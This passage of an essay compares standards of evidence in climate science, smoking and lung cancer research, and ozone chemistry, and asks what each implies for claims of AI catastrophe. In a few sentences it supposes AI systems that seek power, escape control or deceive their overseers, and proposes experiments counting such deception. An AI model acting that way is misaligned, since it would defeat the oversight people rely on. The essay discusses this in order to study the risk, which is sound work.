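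Climate science has one standard for attributing observed changes to causes and another for projecting future changes. To attribute a change to a proposed cause, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC (2007), requires that the change match the response that well-tested models give for that cause and not match any other physically plausible explanation. A projection can't pass this test because there is no observed change to compare. A projection needs a known mechanism, an estimate of how strongly the system responds, and stated assumptions about what people will do. A record of successful earlier projections helps a great deal, but it takes decades to build.

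Evidence can meet the standard for explaining a past event without meeting the standard for forecasting, or the reverse. Investigators can establish why a bridge collapsed without knowing which bridge will collapse next, and climate scientists could say that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet long before they could show that it had.

Several lines of evidence indicate that people caused the observed warming. Natural causes don't fit, as the IPCC explains, because the solar energy reaching the Earth has fallen slightly since the 1970s and big volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a few years. Simulations with only natural influences don't reproduce the warming of the late 20th century or the way temperatures changed at different heights in the atmosphere, while those that add greenhouse gases and sulphate particles roughly match the temperature record. Glaciers have retreated, Arctic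 sea ice has shrunk and the land has warmed faster than the oceans, as the models lead researchers to expect. These lines of evidence aren't fully independent, since researchers use climate models to work out both what human influence should look like and how much the climate varies by itself. As a check on this, the IPCC (2007) reported that even doubling the models' estimate of natural variability was unlikely to make the human signal disappear.

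### From a calculation to an established fact

When Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, he had a mechanism but no evidence that the gas was building up in the atmosphere. That evidence came only after Charles Keeling began measuring the gas continuously in 1958. By 1979 the concentration had risen from about 314 parts per million to 334, and the White House science office wanted to know how far to trust predictions of warming. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days that July to assess them.

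Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, didn't try to predict how much fuel people would burn. They asked what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, and worked through the answer in steps:

1. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. They trusted this figure to within 25%, because researchers had checked the methods of calculation against laboratory measurements.
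2. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, so the initial warming grows.
3. Other effects, such as an increase in low cloud, could reduce the warming. The group looked for any that could cancel it and found none strong enough.

The group estimated a warming of about 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C either way. In the textbook sense, a range of one probable error either way has only even odds of containing the true value. None of the models predicted negligible warming, and the more realistic ones gave between 2°C and 3.5°C. The group's range was wider than the spread of those results, which makes sense when all the models might share a mistake.

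This estimate didn't depend on observed warming. Many people at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades. Charney and colleagues warned that the deep ocean might absorb enough heat to delay visible warming by several decades, so warming might not become clear until a substantial change was inevitable. In the foreword, Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

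In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was still 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Four decades of research had halved the width of the range without changing the best estimate.

Attributing the warming to human influence took longer. The table gives the IPCC's main statement about human influence in each of its assessments. The 1990 wording comes from Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021), and the rest from Carbon Brief's *How the AR6 WG1 summary for policymakers compares to its predecessor*.

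| Year | What the IPCC concluded | Probability implied by the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection from observations was "not likely for a decade or more" | None given |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate" | None given |
| 2001 | Rising greenhouse gases were "likely" to have caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | At least 66% |
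| 2007 | Rising greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | At least 95% |
| 2021 | It was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

In its 1990 report, the IPCC stated without qualification that human emissions were increasing greenhouse gases and that this would warm the Earth's surface further. It could not yet attribute the warming already observed to human activity. A scientist who worked on all six IPCC assessments, writing in The Hill, called the 1990 verdict on attribution "not proven".

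The table can also mislead, because the claims changed as well as the certainty. In 2013 the IPCC said that people were the dominant cause of the warming. In 2021 it called it unequivocal that people had warmed the planet, which is a weaker claim because it doesn't specify how much. The 2021 assessment gave a separate best estimate that people had caused 1.07°C of warming since the late 19th century, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. Natural influences such as the sun and volcanoes had changed the temperature by no more than about 0.1°C in either direction.

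### What governments knew when they first acted

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The IPCC's most recent full assessment at the time, from 1990, contained little observational evidence of human influence. Governments were therefore acting on a projection based on physics, a measured rise in carbon dioxide, and models that agreed on the direction of change. Scientists did not yet agree that human activity had caused the observed warming.

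The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialised countries in 1997, two years after the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence. The order of events doesn't prove that better evidence produced the stronger treaty, since cost and politics also mattered, and companies that stood to lose from regulation exploited the remaining uncertainty. Governments took some action before the evidence met the full climate standard, but the limited commitments they made in 1992 are not a precedent for drastic action on a projection alone.

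### How the IPCC grades its confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a formal method for assigning a level of confidence to each finding. Lead authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines. They then combine the two grades into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for combining them, and the same pair of grades can lead to different levels of confidence.

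The IPCC rates confidence separately from probability, which has its own scale, where "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors are supposed to give a probability only when their confidence in the underlying analysis is high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only their grades for evidence and agreement. They are also told not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, which would rule out Scott Alexander's suggestion of giving 50% to anything about which we are totally uncertain.

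An IPCC-style panel on AI catastrophe would probably report limited evidence and low agreement, and decline to give a number. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. But two other parts of the IPCC's guidance would make it hard for the panel to say nothing more. Authors have to pay attention to unlikely outcomes with very large or irreversible consequences. They should also consider judging causes and effects separately when a finding is conditional, because they may be very sure that one event would lead to another but quite unsure that the first will happen. The panel could therefore report how likely a power-seeking AI would be to escape control, even if its members disagreed about whether anyone will build one.

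Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. Agreement in the literature also calls for caution. Lynas (2021) examined a random 3,000 of the 88,125 climate-related papers published since 2012 and found only four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. But many climate papers take human-caused warming for granted while studying something else, so they add to the agreement without adding evidence for the cause.

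### Scoring old projections

Climate modellers often test a model by checking whether it reproduces past temperatures. This test is weaker than it sounds, because modellers may have adjusted the model with that record in mind. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues used a harder test in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, comparing projections published from 1970 onwards with what happened after publication.

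They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected a series of future temperatures and stated the carbon dioxide levels they assumed. They found 11 papers with 14 projections, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC assessments, for a total of 17. Including every paper that met fixed criteria guards against the hindsight that weakened the ground sloth example. They scored each projection through 2017, or through its last year if that came sooner. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years was too short to separate warming from natural ups and downs.

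On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning the difference between the two could plausibly have been zero. Four showed too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail this test for a reason that has nothing to do with climate science. If a modeller assumes that people will burn more coal than they do, the projected temperature will be too high even if the physics is perfect. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, of how much warming each model produced for a given change in forcing. A forcing is anything that alters the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, such as a rise in greenhouse gases. They calculated:

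implied response to doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model assumed that forcing would increase by 1 watt per square metre and projected 0.5°C of warming, but forcing actually increased by 0.8 and the warming was 0.4°C. The projected warming was 25% too high. Yet dividing the warming by the forcing and multiplying by 3.7 gives 1.85°C per doubling in both cases, so the model was right about how the climate responds, and its error came from overestimating emissions.

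With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The most famous example, the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, overestimated subsequent warming by about 54%. But it also assumed forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of roughly a fifth, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

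They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both comparisons. This is a good result, since the obvious forecast for a sceptic in 1970 was little change. Correcting for forcing doesn't make every forecast pass. One projection from 1970 passed on temperature but failed the comparison that allowed for forcing, and two others failed both.

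Some of the early forecasts succeeded partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, so their total forcing was too low. These errors partly cancelled out, and the temperature forecasts were good. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) took the study as evidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons", which is too generous a description of those early models.

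The 17 projections all concern the same planet over overlapping periods, so their successes are not independent. Chen, Rojas and colleagues, in *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2021 assessment, judged past projections broadly consistent with later observations, but graded the finding "limited evidence, high agreement". By that grading, the direct record of successful forecasts is one of the less well supported parts of the climate case. Much of the confidence in projections comes from the physics and from other things the models get right.

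### How far the analogy goes

The state of climate science in 1979 supports people who call the climate standard unfair to AI. Nobody had yet attributed any warming to people, and too little time had passed to score the models' forecasts. A critic who demanded both before believing the projection would have rejected a claim that turned out to be right, and waiting would have done more harm because the oceans delay warming. So the fair comparison for the AI catastrophe claim is with the evidence Charney's group had, not with the IPCC's conclusions of 2021.

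Even compared with the climate evidence of 1979, the evidence for the AI claim is much weaker. Charney's group was forecasting the future of a system that already existed. Researchers could measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in a laboratory and check their models against the climate of the time. The physics would be the same in 2030 as in 1979. A future AI system can't be measured yet, and nobody has equations for how it will behave. Disagreement about AI is also much greater. The top of Charney's range was three times the bottom, and every model predicted appreciable warming. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI run from practically zero to 99%, and researchers still dispute whether capable systems would seek power at all.

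Human choice also causes more trouble for AI forecasts. Climate scientists can set people's decisions aside by forecasting what would happen under high or low emissions, because the atmosphere's response doesn't depend on politics. With AI, people also design the system that responds. If developers find a way to build systems that reliably do what they want, they will have changed the equivalent of the physics, not just an input to the forecast. Conditional forecasts about AI are still possible, but they have to specify what sort of system people build as well as how much computing power they use, and nobody knows what sort of system that will be.

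Researchers can experiment on today's AI systems. If the results carry over to much more capable systems, those experiments could support forecasts about AI as laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide supported Charney's forecast about climate. Physicists had strong reasons to think that a carbon dioxide molecule absorbs heat in the atmosphere as it does in a laboratory. There is much less reason to think that a weak AI system's behaviour predicts a stronger one's.

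Climate scientists also make claims about catastrophe that don't meet the climate standard. In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 with very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists poorly understand how ice sheets might collapse. This is a better model for presenting the AI claim than the headline about unequivocal warming, because the IPCC warned governments of a possible disaster without claiming strong evidence for it. However, the IPCC could describe the disaster as a worse version of a well-supported central projection, and there is no agreed central projection for AI.

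### Whether climate science's own bar is too high

Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021), in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, argue that climate scientists demand more proof than they should. They generally require a probability of at least 90% before they call a claim "very likely", and the usual standard for a scientific finding is 95%. In a civil lawsuit in the United States or Britain, the person suing has to show only that the claim is more likely than not. Someone could therefore lose a case over climate damage because an expert witness applied a higher standard than the court requires. Lloyd and colleagues want the IPCC to routinely use the category "more likely than not", which its 2010 guidance had relegated to a note under a table.

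An assessment of tropical cyclones by 11 researchers shows how much a conclusion can depend on which mistake scientists are trying to avoid. Under the conventional approach, which sets a high bar to avoid false alarms, they had low confidence that human influence had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When they asked instead where the balance of evidence lay, ten of the 11 thought that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense worldwide since the early 1980s, and eight thought that people had contributed. The two findings concern slightly different claims, one about individual basins and the other about a global average.

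Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one can both do harm, and those harms affect how much evidence to require. Lloyd and colleagues accept that requiring less evidence means more false alarms. They say they are not asking scientists to lower their standards, and suggest reporting what the evidence supports at several levels of proof. That seems sensible, since a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall can then use a different level from a researcher testing a theory. The IPCC's present wording can also mislead people. In one survey, members of the public took "very likely" to mean 65–75%.

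Other scientists have resisted similar proposals. Lloyd and Oreskes describe how critics of a new method for linking extreme weather to climate change feared it would loosen accepted standards and even lead people to reject the scientific method. Lloyd, Shepherd and colleagues (2022) reply in *Values in Models and Attribution methods for Climate Change in Extreme Events* that the objections "missed their targets", though this is one side's account. In a related exchange, the physicists Hossenfelder and Palmer objected in *Seeking Certainty on Climate Change* to Oreskes's statement that the IPCC's physical scientists should "declare their job done". They disagreed about whether the physical science needs more work, not about standards of proof. But the disagreement matters for lawsuits, because people sue over damage in particular places, and models are still less reliable about regional rainfall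 than about global temperature.

The proposal also relies on two ideas that are hard to reconcile. Lloyd and colleagues say that the bar is too high "given the actual level of threat", which suggests that a graver threat should need less proof. Yet they support the civil standard by quoting a British ruling that the seriousness of the consequences should make no difference to the standard of proof. Human influence on cyclones would meet the standard under either idea, because the evidence already favours it, but a grave threat that probably won't happen could meet it only under the first.

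Most of the people who worry about AI catastrophe think it is unlikely but would be severe. At a probability of 10%, the claim that it will happen would fail both the climate standard and the standard of a civil court, which requires a claim to be more likely than not. By design, the civil standard does not account for the severity of the consequences, which might justify acting anyway.

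## Smoking and lung cancer: a cause accepted before its mechanism was known

In climate science the mechanism came first, whereas with smoking researchers started by counting deaths. Official medical bodies accepted that cigarettes caused lung cancer decades before anyone could trace how smoke makes a healthy lung cell malignant. Smoking therefore looks like a more lenient benchmark than climate change for warnings about new technology.

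### Looking back from the patients

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. The rate had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals, which was evidence against some doctors' view that hospitals had simply got better at diagnosing it. The main suspects were tobacco and dirty air from cars, tarred roads, factories and coal fires. Smoking was so common that a comparison group of non-smokers was hard to find. Kinlen (2005), in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, puts the share of British men who smoked in 1950 at 80%.

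In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Richard Doll, a doctor, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, compared patients who had lung cancer with patients who didn't. Between April 1948 and October 1949, their interviewers visited lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals. For each one, they questioned a patient without cancer of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. This is a case-control study, which starts with people who already have a disease and looks back for something that sets them apart. Hill later proposed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal.

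Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 (0.3%) had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 (4.2%) of the 649 men without it. There were 60 women in each group, and 19 of those with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 32 of the others. A case-control study can't measure risk directly, because the researchers decide how many sick people to include. But it does give an odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of the risks when a disease is rare. For the men, the odds ratio is:

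(647 smokers ÷ 2 non-smokers) / (622 smokers ÷ 27 non-smokers) ≈ 14

That number is uncertain, since one more non-smoker among the cancer patients would have cut it by a third. The link with heavy smoking was better supported. Among the men who smoked, 26% of the lung cancer patients had smoked the equivalent of at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the other patients.

The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, so they could have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at 209 people whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers' expectations had affected the answers, these people's recorded smoking habits would have resembled those of real lung cancer patients. Instead, they matched those of patients without lung cancer. Patients might also have blamed cigarettes for their chest trouble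 and exaggerated how much they smoked, but patients with other respiratory diseases didn't report unusually heavy smoking.

The lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than the others to say that they inhaled (61.6% against 67.2%), which is odd if smoke causes the disease. Doll and Hill had expected inhalers to be worse off and called the result anomalous, although the gap disappeared in a wider comparison. *The British Doctors' Study (1951–2001)* reports that in a later study of women doctors, deep inhaling was more common among those who got lung cancer.

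Doll and Hill had no evidence about which substance in tobacco smoke was responsible for lung cancer. The only carcinogen anyone had found in the smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticides on the crop. They nevertheless concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer. They had considered whether something else could cause both smoking and, 20 to 50 years later, cancer, but they couldn't think of anything. Thun recounts in *When truth is unwelcome* (2005) that Doll was surprised at the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and doctors to accept their conclusion.

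### Following people before they fell ill

A cohort study avoids biased memories because researchers record people's habits first and then wait to see who dies. In October 1951 Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to Britain's doctors, who were easy to trace because they had to keep their details up to date on the medical register. About 34,440 men, 69% of the male doctors then alive, sent usable replies, according to *Mortality in relation to smoking*. In the United States, E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society had 22,000 volunteers recruit about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69. The volunteers later reported which of the men had died, and Hammond and Horn obtained the death certificates.

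Both teams published their first results in 1954. *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (Doll and Hill, 1954) again linked smoking to lung cancer. Hammond and Horn had followed their men for only about 20 months, but they were already willing to say that the association was causal. Both men had been heavy cigarette smokers and had switched to pipes by the time they presented their results, as Mendes recounts in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*. They later concluded that pipes caused cancer too.

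The US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, compiled the results of longer follow-up. Burney (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, gives these yearly death rates from lung cancer for the British doctors:

| Smoking | Deaths per 100,000 men |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Light | 47 |
| Moderate | 86 |
| Heavy | 166 |

The lung cancer death rate among heavy smokers was about 24 times that of non-smokers, although the table includes only 84 deaths. Hammond and Horn recorded more deaths. After 44 months, their yearly rate was 12.8 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked and 127.2 among men who had smoked only cigarettes, a tenfold difference. In both studies, men who quit had a lower risk than men who kept smoking, and among those who quit, the risk was lowest for those who had stopped longest.

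Cohort studies have their own weakness, because the people who take part may be unusual. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Foundation, pressed this objection. If dying people tend not to fill in questionnaires, and this is truer of non-smokers than of smokers, the non-smokers in the study will look healthier than non-smokers really are. But this effect should fade over time, because people who were close to death at the start soon die, and the later deaths are among people who were well enough to reply.

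### Tar, mice and damaged airways

Researchers could not make some teenagers smoke for forty years and forbid others to, so they experimented on animals. Ernst Wynder painted cigarette tar on the skin of laboratory animals for long periods and produced tumours, some malignant. Other laboratories got the same result. Another team put tar directly on the airways of dogs, and the dogs developed wart-like growths.

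Experiments with smoke itself were less convincing. Mice that breathed it for up to 200 days mostly developed inflammation and an abnormal build-up of cells in their airways. R. D. Passey spent five years trying to produce lung tumours in mice, rats and hamsters with strong cigarette smoke and called his failure "a striking negative result". Burney judged the experiments as a whole inconclusive because nobody could tell whether the negative results were real or came from the difficulty of the methods.

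Oscar Auerbach and his colleagues examined some 25,000 sections from the airways of 117 dead patients. Abnormal cell changes were rarest in the 16 non-smokers, became more common as smoking increased, and were most common in the 34 patients who had died of lung cancer, all of them smokers. Chemists had also found benzpyrene in cigarette smoke. The same chemical occurs in soot, which had caused scrotal cancer in chimney sweeps since the eighteenth century.

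By 1959 Burney could describe a possible mechanism:

1. Burning tobacco produces tar that contains carcinogens such as benzpyrene.
2. The smoker inhales the tar, and mucus slowly carries it up towards the windpipe.
3. The mucus stalls where the cilia (tiny hairs that move it along) are damaged or missing, so tar stays in contact with the cells underneath.
4. Those cells become malignant.

Researchers had evidence for parts of this. Wynder had shown that tar could cause cancer on an animal's skin, and an experiment on airways from freshly killed calves had shown particles collecting where the cilia were missing. But nobody had followed the whole process in a person, and Burney said that the mechanism of cancer growth in the lung had "never been demonstrated". So when doctors accepted smoking as a cause, they had a partial mechanism with a large gap at the last step. In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko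 and colleagues helped fill that gap by showing that a product of benzpyrene attaches to the DNA of p53, a gene that helps prevent tumours, at the same places where lung cancers often have mutations.

### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's answer

Ronald Fisher, who pioneered the randomised experiment, accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but not that smoking caused it. He argued that genes influence whether people smoke and that groups with different genes would probably have different cancer rates. To support the first claim, he cited a study in which identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. If the same genes made people crave cigarettes and develop lung cancer, smokers would die of it more often even if cigarettes were harmless.

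A bigger cohort wouldn't have answered him, because its smokers and non-smokers could still have differed genetically. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that only a randomised trial lasting from youth to old age could strictly refute the idea. The closest substitute is to compare identical twins of whom only one smokes. Researchers didn't do this until 1996, when they found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked.

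In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered Fisher with an argument based on the size of the effect. They said the extra risk was too great for some indirect association to explain. To see why, suppose that smoking does nothing and a hidden gene does all the harm. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the gene, p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it, and r the number of times it multiplies a person's risk. Then:

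smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = [1 + p₁(r − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

If the gene is more common among smokers, this ratio can't be greater than either p₁ ÷ p₀ or r. So if smokers have nine times the risk and smoking causes none of it, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and must multiply the risk by at least nine.

Few genes could meet both conditions, as some invented numbers show:

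| Non-smokers with the gene | Smokers with the gene | How much the gene multiplies risk | Resulting risk ratio for smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 9 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 90% | 100 | 8.3 |
| 5% | 100% | 20 | 10.3 |

Only the last gene could produce the ninefold risk, and every smoker but only one non-smoker in twenty would have to carry it. A gene carried by 20% of non-smokers would be ruled out, since 180% of smokers would need to have it. Leppälä (2023) notes in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* that later statisticians combined the two conditions into a single stricter limit. If the gene's link with smoking is as strong as its effect on cancer, both ratios have to be about 17.5 to produce a ninefold risk.

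The heavy smokers among the British doctors are even harder for Fisher to explain. Their risk was about 24 times that of non-smokers, so no more than about 4% of non-smokers could carry the gene, and the gene would also have to be more common the more cigarettes people smoked. Nor does the gene explain the lower risk among men who had given up, because quitting doesn't change a person's genes. Fisher could have replied that people who find it easy to stop have different genes from people who don't, but he would then have needed a gene that predicted who would start, how much they would smoke and whether they would stop.

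Cornfield's inequality doesn't rule out such a gene, and it assumes the ninefold ratio is accurate, so it doesn't help if the ratio comes from a biased sample. A hidden factor could also explain some of the effect. A gene twice as common among smokers could at most double their apparent risk, which would leave at least a 4.5-fold difference for smoking to explain.

Leppälä says the 1959 paper dealt Fisher's hypothesis a "deathblow". *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* instead credits the historical trend, because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades and a population's genes don't change that quickly. The trend rules out genes as an explanation for the rise, but it can't show that cigarettes were responsible, since traffic had also increased. Cornfield's inequality helps here because it applies to exhaust fumes as well as genes. For fumes to be the real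 cause, smokers would have to be at least nine times as likely as non-smokers to breathe dangerous amounts.

### The official verdicts

Three years before Cornfield's paper, the Dutch researcher R. Korteweg suggested a standard of evidence. Korteweg (1956) wrote in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations into an Association between Smoking and Lung Cancer* that mathematical proof that smoking caused lung cancer would never be possible. He argued that before acting, people should have strong indications that smoking was an important cause, and that it should be highly improbable that anything else was the main one. He thought each failed attempt to find another explanation made the second condition easier to meet.

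Several medical bodies accepted that smoking causes lung cancer before the mechanism was fully understood. In 1957 a study group set up by four American health organisations, including the National Cancer Institute, said the evidence established "beyond reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of the most common type of lung cancer. Britain's Medical Research Council reached a similar conclusion that year. In 1959 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, called smoking the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer, although the tobacco industry's scientific spokesman, Clarence Little, was still saying there was not enough definitive evidence.

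The next Surgeon General, Luther Terry, then appointed a committee to review the evidence, and the Public Health Service published the committee's report, *Smoking and Health*, in January 1964. By then there were many more studies. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a summary odds ratio of 5.43 for 25 case-control studies of lung cancer, all but two of which found a statistically significant link. In seven cohort studies, with 1,123,000 men in total, the death rate from lung cancer was on average 10.8 times as high among smokers as among nonsmokers, ranging from 4.9 to 20.2 times across the studies.

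The committee set aside two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. These studies compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to have a job, and didn't record which workers smoked. The committee also examined how the men who hadn't replied might have changed the cohort results. It concluded that smoking was a serious enough hazard "to warrant appropriate remedial action".

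Berkson still disagreed, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diagnosis* (2022). Agreement among experts was broad but not complete, as it is on climate change. Further evidence came from the British doctors, many of whom gave up smoking. Over the first 20 years of the study, lung cancer became relatively less common among the doctors as a group, while other cancers did not.

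### Why different biases matter

Fisher's gene, if it existed, would have distorted all 25 case-control studies and seven cohorts in the same direction, so they were not 32 independent lines of evidence. Another hundred such studies would have had the same problem. The case was strong because researchers had also used methods that a hidden gene couldn't affect.

Epidemiologists now call this approach triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining results from approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Under the paper's minimum conditions, the approaches must address the same causal question, and researchers must allow for differences in how long and when people were exposed. Researchers must also identify the main biases of each approach and, where possible, the direction in which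 each would shift the result. Running several statistical methods on the same data doesn't count, because they would all be affected by the same bad measurements and missing information.

Nobody had written these conditions down in the 1950s, but the smoking evidence meets them fairly well:

| Evidence | What might have misled researchers | Evidence without that problem |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control studies | Patients or interviewers exaggerating past smoking | Cohort studies, which recorded smoking before the diagnosis |
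| Cohort studies | Unusual people agreeing to take part | Doll and Hill's hospital study, in which no patient refused an interview |
| Case-control and cohort studies together | A gene that affects both smoking and cancer | Experiments in which researchers chose which animals got tar; the rise in lung cancer over time |
| Animal experiments | Animal skin reacting differently from human lungs | Every study of human smokers |
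| The rise in lung cancer over time | Better diagnosis, or more traffic | Cohort studies, which compared men living in the same period |

Studies with opposite biases are especially useful when they agree. If lung cancer patients exaggerated their smoking, the case-control studies would have overstated the danger of cigarettes. In the cohort studies, a man who quit after reporting that he smoked would still count as a smoker until the next questionnaire, which would understate the danger. Both methods found a large risk anyway. For bias to explain the whole result, nearly every row of the table would need a different error, and all the errors would have to make cigarettes look more dangerous than they are.

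### Whether a cause needs a mechanism

The Russo-Williamson thesis, which the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007, is that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally requires both evidence that the cause and effect are associated and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Each kind of evidence is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. An association might come from a hidden factor, but this is less likely if there is a known mechanism. A mechanism might be too weak to matter, or some other process might cancel it out, and only data on outcomes can show whether either is the case.

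Smoking looks like a counterexample to the thesis. If the thesis requires knowing the full mechanism, nobody should have accepted that smoking causes lung cancer until 1996 at the earliest, which is absurd. Critics can also point out that Cornfield's argument relies only on the size of the association and how it could have arisen, with no appeal to biology. The inhalation experiments, which should have been the most direct test of the mechanism, gave mostly discouraging results.

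Defenders of the thesis can reply that it requires only good evidence that some mechanism exists, and there was evidence of one by the late 1950s. The Medical Research Council cited the carcinogens in smoke as a rational basis for believing that smoking was a cause. This version of the thesis fits the history much better but is much less demanding. Tar causing cancer on a mouse's back is evidence of some mechanism, but a well-designed trial in which the treated patients recover is also evidence of one, though weaker. If a trial can count as evidence of a mechanism, the thesis hardly requires two kinds of evidence.

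The philosopher Ronald Giere put less emphasis on mechanism in his account of causes. For Giere, smoking causes cancer in a population if the probability of cancer would be different if everyone smoked than if nobody did, and association studies are the way to find out. The philosopher Erik Weber thinks one can accept this account and still want evidence of both correlation and mechanism. *Responses to criticisms*, which defends a broader version of the thesis called Evidential Pluralism, argues against Weber that Giere's account can't explain why it is rational for scientists to look for a mechanism once they have found a correlation.

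That objection seems weak to me as a defence of making mechanisms a requirement.

Knowing the mechanism can raise confidence in a causal claim and suggest how to make a product safer, but not every causal claim needs one. The smoking case supports a looser rule, that the less researchers know about the mechanism, the stronger the evidence they need from the association itself.

### What smoking researchers had that forecasters lack

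The association could support a causal conclusion because so many people smoked and so many died. Average consumption in the United States rose from 54 cigarettes per person in 1900 to 4,345 in 1963, according to Mendes, and more than 29,000 Americans died of lung cancer in 1956. Applying Cornfield's inequality requires a risk ratio, which is calculated from deaths among people who were exposed and people who weren't. Nobody has been exposed to a technology that hasn't been built, so there are no deaths to compare. Extinction is an even harder case because it could happen only once and would leave no unexposed group for comparison.

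Someone who warned in 1900 that mass-produced cigarettes would cause an epidemic of lung cancer would have been right, but could not have met the standard of evidence applied in 1964. The best available evidence would have been the cancers of chimney sweeps, which suggested that the products of burning could be dangerous. This justified suspicion and perhaps some animal experiments, but it was far from proof. The evidence that eventually convinced the medical authorities existed only because millions of people had smoked for decades and many were already dying.

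By the standard applied to smoking, the AI catastrophe claim could be accepted despite gaps in the mechanism, such as not knowing exactly how an AI system would come to seek power. The claim would still need evidence from counted harms, and deaths from extinction can't be counted before it happens.

AI researchers can do better than Doll and Hill on the earlier steps of the argument, because Doll and Hill could not assign people to smoke. Researchers can train many copies of an AI system in different ways, assign the training at random and count how often each version deceives its overseers. Applying the results to more capable systems is difficult, and the animal experiments on smoking show that this kind of extrapolation can err in both directions. Passey's rodents breathed strong smoke for years without getting lung tumours, and a regulator who relied on them would have concluded that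 cigarettes were safe. Wynder's animals did get cancer, but from tar painted on their skin rather than from inhaled smoke.

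## CFCs and the ozone layer: a mechanism acted on before damage was observed

Chemists worked out how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer before anyone had seen any damage. The order was reversed for smoking, where researchers counted deaths long before they understood the mechanism. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. At the time, nobody had measured a loss of ozone or even found a CFC molecule in the stratosphere, the region more than about 10 kilometres up that holds most of the ozone. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, although there was still no accepted evidence of damage.

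### Molina and Rowland's argument

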